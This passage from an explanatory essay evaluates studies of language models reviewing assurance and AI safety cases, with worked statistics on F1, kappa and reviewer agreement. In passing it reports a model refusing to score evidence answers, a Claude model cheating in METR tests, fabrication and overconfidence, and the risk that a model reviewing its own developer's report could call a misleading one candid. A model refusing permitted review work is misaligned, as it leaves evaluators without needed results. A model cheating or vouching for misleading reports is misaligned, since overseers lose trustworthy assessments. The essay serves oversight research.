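Suppose 40 of 100 defeaters should score 2. A classifier gives 50 defeaters a 2, and 30 of those scores are correct. Its precision is 30/50, or 0.60, and its recall is 30/40, or 0.75, so its F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Rohlinger and colleagues calculated F1 for each possible score, then averaged the results, giving more weight to common scores.

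Calculating F1 requires a correct answer for every item, but when one reviewer gives a defeater a 1 and the other gives it a 2, there is no agreed answer. The figure of 0.84 seems to come from counting the classifier as correct if it matched either reviewer. Against one reviewer at a time, the same classifier's F1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

Matching at least one reviewer was easy where the two disagreed, because they had given only 1s and 2s for "What" and "Why", so either score matched one of them. The reviewers' totals and kappa imply that a program could have matched at least one reviewer on about 40 of the 42 cruise-control "Whys" by giving every one a 2 without reading it. The trained classifier did nearly this, giving a 2 to 40 of the 42.

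Rohlinger and colleagues also say that their method improved agreement by about 40%, but a program that scored at random would appear to make a similar improvement. The researchers had chosen the test's defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, which pushes the reviewers' kappa with each other well below zero. On the cruise-control "Why" scores, that kappa was −0.50, while the classifier's kappas with the two reviewers were −0.09 and 0.10. A program that scored at random would have a kappa of about zero with each reviewer.

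#### Consistency and correctness

The training scores may also be unreliable, because the classifier learned only from scores the reviewers agreed on, and across all the cruise-control defeaters they agreed on "Why" no more often than chance would predict. Many of the agreed scores may therefore be coincidences rather than cases where both reviewers recognised the same quality, and the classifier can't learn what makes a reason good from coincidences.

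Unlike tired reviewers, the classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Goldberg's formulas also benefited from this consistency, but he had diagnoses to show that their predictions were more accurate too. Rohlinger and colleagues had only the reviewers' scores for comparison. The classifier might make the same mistake every time, such as giving a 2 to a detailed complaint about Larch's web search when Larch has no access to the web. Rohlinger and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a person's understanding of context and can miss important facts about the system.

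Software may still be well suited to sorting suggestions. A better test would measure whether the classifier picks out defeaters that developers later confirm, which is something reviewers care about.

### Reviewing a whole assurance case

In the largest of these experiments, models did a job closer to a reviewer's. Yu and colleagues had already turned the four steps of Kelly's review into formal criteria, and they used these to write instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four assurance cases against one criterion at a time, with three kinds of prompt. The researchers ran everything five times because a model can answer the same prompt differently, and this produced 960 reviews.

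The team used five published assurance cases, one of them only as a worked example. The five included a security case for an instant-messaging server, and safety cases for a pump that gives patients painkillers and for software that predicts how traffic around a self-driving car will move. They converted the cases' diagrams into indented text for the models to read. All five cases were small, with 24 to 76 elements, compared with more than 500 in the CERN case.

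#### The three prompts

The plain prompt included an explanation of GSN, a description of one criterion and the assurance case. The model had to give a score from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors) and suggest improvements.

The structured prompt also required the model to identify the box with each problem, explain what was wrong and suggest a fix. When checking form, the model had to list duplicate labels, and when criticising the argument, it had to state each defeater and the box it challenged. If it found no problems, it had to explain why. A good entry for Larch would identify the evidence for sub-claim A, explain that tests in English cannot support a worldwide claim, and suggest testing more languages or narrowing the claim.

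The third prompt added the example, an assurance case together with a person's review of it.

One of the paper's authors then scored all 960 reviews on three qualities. Informativeness is how specifically a review explains the problems and fixes. Coherence is how free it is of invented or nonsensical statements, and usefulness is how much it would help a writer or reviewer. The scale runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages over all four models and all four criteria:

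| Quality | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Coherence | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Usefulness | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| All three | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The structured prompt improved the reviews a lot, mostly by making them more specific. With the plain prompt, models tended to give advice that could apply to almost any assurance case. Coherence improved much less, so the structured prompt led models to give more detail about each problem without making their comments much more reliable. Even with the better prompts, the reviews were only moderately useful.

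Yu and colleagues conclude that the prompt with an example was best, but averaged over the four models, the example had no effect on scores. It slightly improved the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made no difference to GPT-4.1's and lowered GPT-4o's. The researchers picked the example at random, and a carefully chosen one might have helped more.

With the plain prompt, three of the models could identify boxes whose labels broke GSN's naming conventions, but with the structured prompt they sometimes failed to report them. Giving a model a detailed list of things to look for may therefore make it less likely to report anything else.

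DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews overall and GPT-4.1 came close behind.

#### What the models got wrong

All four models sometimes referred to elements that were not in the assurance case, and they also misread existing elements. In the pump's safety case, two different claims had the label G3. The first, that the designers had dealt with the risk of giving too much of the drug, had no support. The second, about giving too little, had evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly reported that the first claim lacked support but wrongly reported the same about the second, probably because it confused the two.

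Duplicate labels were one of the faults that the models had to find. GPT-4.1 once listed all five sets of duplicates in the pump's safety case. No model did this reliably, though they consistently found at least half. The models also overlooked some claims that the writers had marked as unfinished. A short conventional program would find every duplicate and every unfinished claim in a few milliseconds.

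This makes the models' better results on form less impressive, since form is the step where reviewers least need a language model. With the structured prompt, reviews of form had an average usefulness of 2.2 (lower is better), while reviews for the other three criteria averaged between 3.2 and 3.4.

The models also scored poorly at checking whether a document says enough, but for a different reason. The assurance cases referred to supporting documents that the researchers didn't have, so the models couldn't see them. The models flagged these references as problems, and the scorer marked those findings as unhelpful because engineers on the project would already have the documents. An outside reviewer might well have asked for them too. The test doesn't show whether a model would have found a flaw in the supporting documents.

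In the paper's example of a successful criticism, DeepSeek-R1 found that two claims about the traffic-prediction software, one about design and one about operation, relied on the same test logs. Its objection was that the logs might not support both claims if they did not cover both adequately. This is reasonable to check, but the objection is conditional. A model could similarly write that the chemists' 1,000 requests may not support sub-claim A if they do not cover all the ways people might ask Larch for help. The reviewer needs somebody to notice that the requests were all in English and therefore do not cover all those ways.

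#### Scores from the models themselves

The models also scored the assurance cases. Their average scores were similar, from 2.5 to 3.75 on the five-point scale for every combination of model, prompt and criterion, but their scores for individual cases agreed only about as much as would be expected by chance. Yu and colleagues measured this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Over the 12 combinations of prompt and criterion it ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the values were negative, meaning less agreement than expected by chance.

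The models therefore agreed about as often as chance would predict. Kappa is only a rough measure of agreement here, because there were only four assurance cases and most scores were near the middle of the scale. Still, the result gives no reason to rely on one model's score to judge a case. Averaging the scores wouldn't help much either if the models agree only by chance.

#### One scorer and no reference

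The human scores need as much caution as the models'. Two of the paper's authors scored a sample of the reviews separately, then met to agree on guidelines. One of them then scored all 960 alone, and the paper gives no figure for how closely the two had agreed. The reviewers of GPT-4's defeaters agreed little, so a second scorer might have produced a noticeably different table. The comparison between plain and structured prompts is probably reliable because the difference is large, but small differences between models are not reliable.

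A more serious limitation is that the researchers had no expert reviews to compare with the models' reviews. They say such reviews are not public, for commercial and security reasons. Without them, nobody can calculate the models' precision or recall. A review that missed the most dangerous flaw in the pump's safety case could get a 1 for informativeness, coherence and usefulness if it discussed smaller flaws clearly. Duplicate labels are an exception, since anybody can count them without expert reviews.

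The paper that described the messaging server left out the support for some claims to save space, so some of the gaps were not flaws in the reasoning. A model that reported these gaps had read the text correctly, but this is a poor test of whether it can judge if evidence is good enough.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models could help human reviewers but not replace them. Newer models would probably invent fewer elements and overlook fewer labels. To find out whether they also notice important flaws, researchers would still need experts to review the same documents.

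### Do such studies show that the tools help?

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, eight of which described a test of effectiveness. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the tools to work, and that using them might make systems less safe or fail to save money. Yu and colleagues' study came out later, but several of Graydon and Lehman's objections apply to it.

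The weakest tests were quizzes, with questions such as how many kinds of element a GSN diagram has. A model can answer these correctly by repeating the answers from manuals available online. In the GPT-4 Turbo study, the model did much better on the quiz than at finding defeaters, which supports this objection.

Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, researchers used the same method as Gohar and colleagues to ask for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman point out that the human answers were published before the model's training data ended, so the model may have been repeating text it was trained on. The examples were also small, and nobody had established that the human answers were good. Yu and colleagues tried to reduce the first problem by including recent assurance cases, but they accept that the models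 may have been trained on similar ones, and the other two problems remain.

#### Effective compared with what?

Graydon and Lehman also ask what a tool should have to outperform. One candidate is a person with a checklist, rather than a person working alone. If language models are useful because they have learned common kinds of defeater, specialists could list those kinds for reviewers. Greenwell's 33 fallacies are such a list. "Do the tests cover every language that users speak?" could be one line of a checklist, and a reviewer could apply it to Larch without having to check whether a model had made anything up.

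A checklist, like an expert system's rules, can include only the doubts that somebody thought of. A model might raise one that isn't on the list. An experiment could determine whether it does so often enough to justify reading its other suggestions, but none of the studies described here tested this.

Graydon and Lehman note that some published defeaters also duplicate the hazard analysis, because they are equipment failures, such as a loss of power, that engineers should already have looked for. For Larch, "the computer running the filter might crash" is a hazard of this kind, while the English-only tests are a flaw in the argument. A model that mostly lists hazards would add little to a thorough hazard analysis, and a company that treated the list as a substitute might analyse hazards less well. Rohlinger and colleagues mention this criticism and accept that a general search for defeaters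 may not replace safety analysis.

#### Can text from a model be worth checking?

Graydon and Lehman's broadest objection is that language models produce text whether or not it is true. They expect models to repeat common patterns from their training data and do poorly on unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Viger would reply that a defeater is only a question, so an engineer can judge it on its merits. The eight practitioners evidently thought that about a third of the questions were worth adding.

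The disagreement is partly about which use of the tool each side has in mind.

Viger wants to help engineers who are already looking for defeaters. Graydon and Lehman also worry about people who would use a model instead of looking themselves, in which case a missed flaw matters much more than a wasted question.

#### What would the tools save?

Reducing costs was the second most common reason for proposing these tools, after reducing human error. Graydon and Lehman doubt the tools will save much money, because the expensive part of an assurance case is gathering information and thinking about it, and a model mainly saves typing. Yu and colleagues concede part of this point by warning that correcting and filtering a model's reviews could raise costs.

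Bloomfield points out that the struggle to produce an assurance case sometimes helps make it good and sometimes gets in the way. Searching a 500-page document for duplicate labels gets in the way, and nobody would miss having to do it. Working out why 990 refusals might not be enough is useful, because a reviewer who has done it understands Larch better and is more likely to think of the next question, such as whether Larch also refuses in long conversations.

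## Have tools been tested on AI developers' own safety documents?

Researchers have run few experiments testing review tools on documents about AI. They have used language models to estimate how serious the doubts about an AI safety case are, to check AI documentation against the law, and to score what developers publish. Anthropic has also had one of its models criticise the company's own risk report. None of these trials compares a tool's review of a developer's safety case with senior reviewers' work on the same document. Most cover only one step of a review, and the people whose judgements served as the standard were rarely senior.

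### A Delphi panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues wanted probabilities for the parts of a safety case that depend on a forecast, such as whether executives would really shut down a profitable system within a day of learning that it was dangerous. In an ordinary Delphi exercise, specialists answer such questions privately and revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Barrett and colleagues replaced the specialists with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The procedure has five steps:

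1. A program gives each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, so ten of the roles have two copies.
2. Each copy reads a description of the scenario and gives a probability between 0 and 100%. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1.5 so that the answers would differ. At 0 the answers were too similar, and at 2 they were useless.
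3. The program calculates the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the exercise stops.
4. Otherwise, every copy sees the statistics and the individual answers and tries again, for up to five rounds.
5. The program combines the answers in a weighted average. A copy whose answers varied little from round to round gets more weight.

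The weighting in the last step works against the purpose of a Delphi exercise, which is to let experts learn from one another. Suppose one expert answers 60%, 62% and 61% in three rounds, and another answers 20%, 45% and 60% because the other experts' answers changed her mind. The first would get about 20 times as much weight. This method favors experts who don't change their minds, whether or not they are right, while Cooke's classical model favors those who have done well on test questions.

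#### The forecasting test

Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Users had posted the questions after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers compared the panel's forecasts with the average forecast of Metaculus users when each question closed.

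The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus users on these questions, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is impressive because the users sometimes had more than six months of extra news. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, answering "40%" to every question would have given perfect calibration without showing which events were more likely. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the users', so caution may explain some of its better calibration.

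The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If a larger test confirmed this, reviewers could use disagreement within the panel as a warning.

#### Eight doubts about a safety case

The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from a published template for a safety case on cyberattacks. They ran the whole exercise ten times:

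| Defeater | Average probability that it holds | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
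| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Developers see little of how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues meant these figures to help a developer decide which doubts to address first. But seven of the eight lie between 62% and 73%, which gives the developer little reason to put one before another. The model may also be assigning a probability of about two-thirds to any doubt that sounds sensible. A simple check would be to ask the reverse question, how likely serious attacks are to become public, which a consistent panel would put at about 31%.

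The success on Metaculus only weakly supports these figures, because every Metaculus question had a definite answer by a set date, but nobody could look up whether cyber risks "may outpace monitoring".

#### Do reproducible estimates deserve more trust?

Barrett and colleagues argue that the method makes estimates more reproducible and potentially more transparent than human judgement. If a developer's specialist says she is 80% confident, a regulator can't rerun her reasoning, but with a published program the regulator can see what the developer asked the model, repeat the exercise and change the assumptions.

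That protects against cherry-picked figures only if the developer chooses the model, roles and temperature in advance. Otherwise it could try ten set-ups and report only the most favourable result, which would still be reproducible.

Even an honest figure can be reproducible and wrong. The standard deviations in the table show how much the answer changes when someone reruns the panel, not how far it is from the truth. All 50 experts are copies of one model, with the same gaps in their knowledge, so their errors are likely to be related. For a simple average of such experts:

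(error of the average)² = r × s² + (1 − r) × s² / n

Here s is the typical error of one expert, n is the number of experts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each expert is typically wrong by 20 points. If their errors are independent (r = 0), a panel of 50 has a typical error of 2.8 points. If r is 0.5, the typical error is 14.3 points, and even 5,000 experts would reduce it only to 14.1. Reruns would not reveal the shared error because it would be the same every time, and the results would vary by only about 2 points.

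The panel also can't account for events that are missing from its training data and instructions. Its 19% estimate for scheming comes from a model whose training data ended in October 2023, and METR has since seen Claude Opus 4.6 cheat in its tests. Cheating is not the same as scheming, but a specialist would consider whether it changed the odds, while the panel's estimate would stay at 19% unless somebody added the news to its instructions. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving the panel the relevant evidence or letting it search for more.

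Reproducibility is therefore a good reason to trust the record of how the panel reached its eight probabilities. Barrett and colleagues did not compare those probabilities with outcomes or specialists' estimates, which would be needed to trust the probabilities themselves. They propose panels that mix people and models, which may be a better use of the method because people could supply recent facts and notice errors that the copies share.

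### Judging AI documents against the law

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing models against expert reviewers. It measures how well models judge whether documents comply with the EU AI Act, which requires an assessment before a company sells a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers.

Hardly any real documents of this kind are public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini generate 120 excerpts. For each one, the model described a fictional system, profiled whether and how it breached one article of the Act, and wrote a matching excerpt of technical documentation. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. The articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

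#### The experts

Six people judged the excerpts. All were law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers who listed regulation among their specialities. Marino and colleagues had found very few specialists in the Act who were willing and able to do so much work. Three of the six scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

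Agreement among the experts was moderate, at 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several raters and give partial credit for near misses. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one who tended to score low and one who tended to score high. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. Differences in strictness seem to have mattered more here than among the NeurIPS reviewers or MYCIN's judges, even though all six experts had attended the same training session. Other disagreements were about substance. For example, one expert gave an excerpt about credit scoring a 1, while the other two who scored it gave it a 5.

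#### The models

Ten models then scored the same excerpts under similar instructions, although the experts could look things up and the models could not. Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores, using a weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

Squaring the differences means that a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Here are five of the ten models:

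| Model | Weighted kappa | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The models tested are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

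Some of the weaker models were lenient. o3 mini scored 54% of the excerpts above the experts' median and fewer than 2% below it. If a regulator used such a model for screening, most of the model's mistakes would favour the company. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made it worse on the study's other three measures.

#### What the agreement is worth

Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 don't show that the model agrees with experts better than they agree with one another, because the median of three scores leaves out differences between the experts that alpha counts. On the disputed credit-scoring excerpt, a model that answered 5 would match the median, even though one expert thought a breach was very likely. A fairer test would also compare each expert with the median of the others.

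The breaches were also planted. One model wrote excerpts with or without a deliberate breach, and other models looked for the breaches. The flaw in Larch's safety case is instead an oversight, because the chemists who wrote the test requests didn't think about languages at all. Marino and colleagues tried to make the breaches subtle after simpler instructions had produced obvious ones, but a planted breach may still be easier to find than an oversight.

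An excerpt about one article is also much simpler than a safety case. Compliance professionals told the researchers that real assessments often involve long discussions between lawyers, engineers and regulators. The benchmark doesn't include these discussions or cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models like Larch. Marino and colleagues suggest adding both, along with real documents if companies will release them. They also warn that developers could learn to write documents that get favorable results from the model doing the assessment.

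### Scoring what developers publish

Models did worse in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), where people and models scored how similar two AI safety policy documents were on topics such as safety testing and staff education. The people agreed closely with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by an average of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale. The worst model listed in *AIReg-Bench* was off by less than 0.8. A possible explanation, suggested in *Automated Analysis*, is that its models had no worked examples or detailed rubric. That is plausible, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it.

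*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a tool that scores how complete an AI model's documentation is. The tool searches for information on each topic, and three language models label what it finds "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent". The tool then uses the majority label. Larch's refusal test would probably count as "Detailed", since 990 refusals out of 1,000 is a specific result. The label would be the same whether the chemists had tested one language or fifty, unless the criteria covered languages.

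*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates AI companies on how much they disclose, used AI agents only to help find information about six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. The agents found useful material but could not replace the researchers' own search. People checked every item the agents retrieved, which catches irrelevant or misread documents but can't reveal those the agents overlooked. The companies in the index averaged about 41 out of 100, so any tool that reads only public documents will miss a lot of information.

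A tool could apply an existing reporting standard to tests of chemical and biological dangers like Larch's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), revised after comments from 23 outside experts, sets out what a developer should disclose about such tests. A model report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three. It recommended, for instance, that developers publish example test items. If Larch's maker had done so, readers might have noticed that the requests were all in English.

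Researchers could have a model grade the same three reports and compare its grades with the published assessment. This test would use real documents and fixed criteria. It would show whether the model can detect missing information, which is Kelly's third step, but not whether it can judge the argument.

### Checking the evidence behind the documents

Models can also help produce the evidence, for example by deciding which of Larch's answers count as refusals. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that gathers test results relevant to the EU's Code of Practice. Two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored other models' test answers, and two people independently scored a random sample of those answers. The models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

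Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. Such refusals could be a serious problem for a tool that reviews evidence about dangerous abilities. If Larch's maker asked such a model to check the 400 harmful answers used to test the filter, the model might decline to read the most important ones.

Anthropic has used a model to search for problems on a far larger scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company found its filters had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during that time for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30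 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Because the model was screening transcripts, reading the ones it flagged could show how many were false alarms, but not how many harmful conversations it had missed. Anthropic could partly check for misses by counting how many of the deliberate attempts the model had flagged.

### Models that review their own developer's report

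Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters in its risk report of August 2026. Before publishing the report, the company had its model Mythos 5 review a draft, which took the model 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 had access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and had to determine whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

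The model first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Its review described the section it covered as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. It described part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said that a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed and that some of Anthropic's tests had leaked into training data. Finally, it said that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a less specific account.

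Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it released the report anyway.

These criticisms are more useful than most in the experiments on assurance cases, because Mythos 5 had access to more than the document. A reader with only the draft could not have learned that a safeguard had failed more often than the draft implied. The six people described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had no such access. They expected hazard and risk analyses behind the safety case, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had any.

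The only known check on Mythos 5's review came from Anthropic, the company under review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one. Outsiders can't judge whether the review overstated the importance of the redacted incident. Anthropic's agreement with the three criticisms is some evidence that they were sound, since the company had little reason to accept unfair ones. But it doesn't show that the review found every problem, which someone with the same access would have to check by searching the same records independently.

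Another reason to give the model's praise less weight than its criticisms is that the report is partly meant to assess whether Claude models might deceive people or work against them. If Mythos 5 were inclined to do so, it might also call a misleading report candid, so relying on its approval assumes part of what the report is meant to establish. Staff can check a criticism without trusting the model, by looking up whether the safeguard failed.

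Anthropic has made such reviews a regular practice. Its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 both include a review by Claude of the alignment assessment, the part about whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The same documents also contain reasons to check a model's reviews carefully. Opus 4.8's listed shortcomings compared with human researchers include fabrication, ignoring corrections and skipping easy checks. Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was unsure of in what Anthropic called a "surprising number" of cases.

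Mythos 5's task was also narrower than an expert review. METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's previous risk report, on AI that automates research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 a different question, whether the new report was faithful to what the company knew. With the same access to Larch's maker, a model could confirm that the chemists ran 1,000 tests, that Larch refused 990 requests and that the company left nothing out. Its review could be accurate without considering whether tests in English justify a worldwide release.

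## How would one show that a tool matches senior reviewers?

A tool could match senior reviewers by finding the same flaws, ranking them in the same order of importance, or reaching the same verdict. Each of these needs its own test, because a tool can do one and fail at the others.

### Flaws, ranking and verdict

Suppose three senior reviewers agree that Larch's safety case has five flaws. From most to least serious, the flaws are that the tests were only in English, the filter was never tried on Larch's own answers, the word "usable" is undefined, the test records are missing dates, and two boxes have the same label. The reviewers reject the case for a worldwide release.

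A tool that reports all five flaws matches the reviewers' list. But if it puts the duplicate label first and the English-only tests last, it doesn't match their ranking, and a reader who stops after two items will miss the most important flaw. A tool that rejects the safety case only because of the duplicate label matches their verdict by luck, and it would accept another safety case that had inadequate tests but no duplicate labels.

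For the list, the natural measures are again recall (how much the tool finds) and precision (how few of its objections are false alarms). For the ranking, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of flaws:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five flaws make ten pairs. If the tool swaps the two most serious flaws, tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Tau is also 0.8 if the tool swaps the two least serious flaws, though that mistake hardly matters. A tester should therefore also count how often the most serious flaw appears near the top of the tool's list.

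When comparing the tool's verdicts with the reviewers', the tester should count the two kinds of error separately. Rejecting a safety case that the reviewers would accept wastes the developer's time, while accepting one that they would reject could put a dangerous system on sale.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Most parts of a safety case are sound, so a tool can agree with reviewers most of the time without finding anything. Suppose a safety case has 200 elements and the reviewers consider 20 of them flawed. Here are three invented tools:

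| | Flaws found (of 20) | False alarms | Agreement with reviewers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Tool B | 15 | 18 | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| Tool C | 8 | 2 | 93% | 0.50 |

Tool A flags nothing, so it agrees with the reviewers only on the 180 sound elements. Tool B finds three-quarters of the flaws, but it agrees with the reviewers less often than Tool A does because its 18 false alarms outnumber the 15 flaws it finds.

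Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, distinguishes the two tools. Tool B flags 33 elements, or 16.5%. If it had picked them at random, it and the reviewers would both call an element flawed 0.10 × 0.165 = 1.65% of the time and both call it sound 0.90 × 0.835 = 75.15% of the time, so chance agreement is 76.8%. Its actual agreement is 88.5%, so kappa is (0.885 − 0.768) / (1 − 0.768), or about 0.50. For Tool A, chance agreement and actual agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

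But kappa doesn't distinguish Tool B, which misses five flaws, from Tool C, which misses 12. A reviewer who wants suggestions would probably prefer B and put up with its false alarms. Anyone who reports a tool's kappa should therefore report its recall and precision too.

### The limit set by disagreement

Even a perfect tool can't agree perfectly with reviewers who disagree with one another. We can estimate the limit by treating each reviewer's score much as Cortes and Lawrence did, as a judgement shared by all reviewers plus that reviewer's own opinion, leaving leniency aside for now. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.49, the shared judgement accounts for 49% of the variation in each one's scores. A tool that predicted the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with either reviewer at 0.7, the square root of 0.49. The tool can't predict the rest of the variation, which comes from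 each reviewer's own opinion.

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' scores vary by the same amount, and that their individual opinions are unrelated to each other, to the shared judgement and to the tool's errors. Some of these assumptions may fail. If both reviewers learned the job at the same consultancy and never think about languages, their blind spot counts as shared judgement, and copying it raises a tool's score. A tool trained on one reviewer's past work could also exceed 0.7 with her by learning her habits, without agreeing any more with other reviewers.

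The limit helps in interpreting published figures. A human colleague correlates with the reviewer at 0.49, so a tool that reaches 0.6 agrees with her better than her colleague does but falls short of the 0.7 limit. Outperforming the colleague is less remarkable than it sounds, because the tool, like Goldberg's formulas, may lack the personal quirks that lower a human reviewer's score.

Averaging several reviewers cancels out some of their individual opinions and raises the limit:

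limit = √(n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0.49, the limit is 0.81 for the average of two reviewers, 0.86 for three and 0.91 for five. A claim that a tool "correlates at 0.8 with experts" therefore means little unless we know how many experts' scores the researchers averaged.

Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. If a tool scored every safety case two points higher than the reviewers did, it would correlate with them perfectly but might still accept cases they would reject.

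### Ways to test a tool

#### Blinded grading

Senior specialists can grade reviews without knowing which ones a tool wrote, as MYCIN's judges did with prescriptions. A review of a safety case is harder to disguise than a prescription, because a language model's review may be longer and more polished. To hide these differences, the organiser can put every objection into the same short form (where the flaw is, what it is, why it matters and how serious it is). The organiser can then ask the graders to guess which reviews came from the tool. The blinding has failed if they usually guess correctly.

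Blinded grading credits a tool for a good objection that isn't on anyone's list, whereas a comparison with a fixed list would count it as a false alarm. But blinded grading can't expose a flaw that the graders also miss. It helps if the graders read the safety case and write their own objections before seeing anyone else's.

#### Planted flaws

A specialist can take a reasonably sound safety case and add flaws on purpose, so that the tester knows what reviewers should find. For example, she could start with a version of Larch's case that reports tests in 30 languages and delete the tests in 29 of them. The tester can then measure the recall of people and tools on the same flaws.

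Human reviewers may do worse than expected on such a test. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper. A tool could match these reviewers and still miss most of the errors.

Somebody also has to think of each planted flaw, so finding them is weak evidence that a tool would notice something new. If the original document is public, a language model may have memorized it in training and detect the change by comparison. And a tool that objects to missing languages in every safety case will flag Larch's flaw without having understood anything. To catch this, the tester can also give the tool a repaired version and check that the objection disappears.

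#### A held-out expert

A comparison with a held-out expert tests whether a tool fits in with a group of reviewers as well as one of its members does. The best-known version is the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed for deciding when a model can replace people who label data. At least three people and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. For safety cases, the test would run like this:

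1. Set aside one reviewer, Ann.
2. For each item, check whether the model's judgement or Ann's is closer to those of the remaining reviewers. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate how often the model is at least as close as Ann, and how often Ann is at least as close as the model.
4. The model beats Ann if its share is significantly higher than hers minus a margin. The suggested margin for experts is 20 percentage points, because their time is expensive.
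5. Repeat this with each of the other reviewers set aside. The model passes if it beats at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

Because of the margin, a model can "beat" a reviewer who did better than it did. Suppose the model and Ann tie on 70 of 100 items, the model is closer on 12, and Ann is closer on 18. The model's share is 82% and Ann's is 88%, but the model still beats her because the gap is significantly smaller than the 20-point margin. If it got the same result against the other two reviewers, it would pass. Calderon and colleagues chose the margin with the cost of labelling in mind, and they accept other values if researchers can justify them. For safety cases, the harm a mistake could do is a good reason to use a smaller margin.

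A worse problem is that when flaws are rare, a tool can pass without finding any. Suppose three reviewers all flag the same 20 of 200 elements. Tool A, which flags nothing, ties with each of them on the other 180, so its share is 90% and theirs is 100%. The 10-point gap is well within the margin, so Tool A passes.

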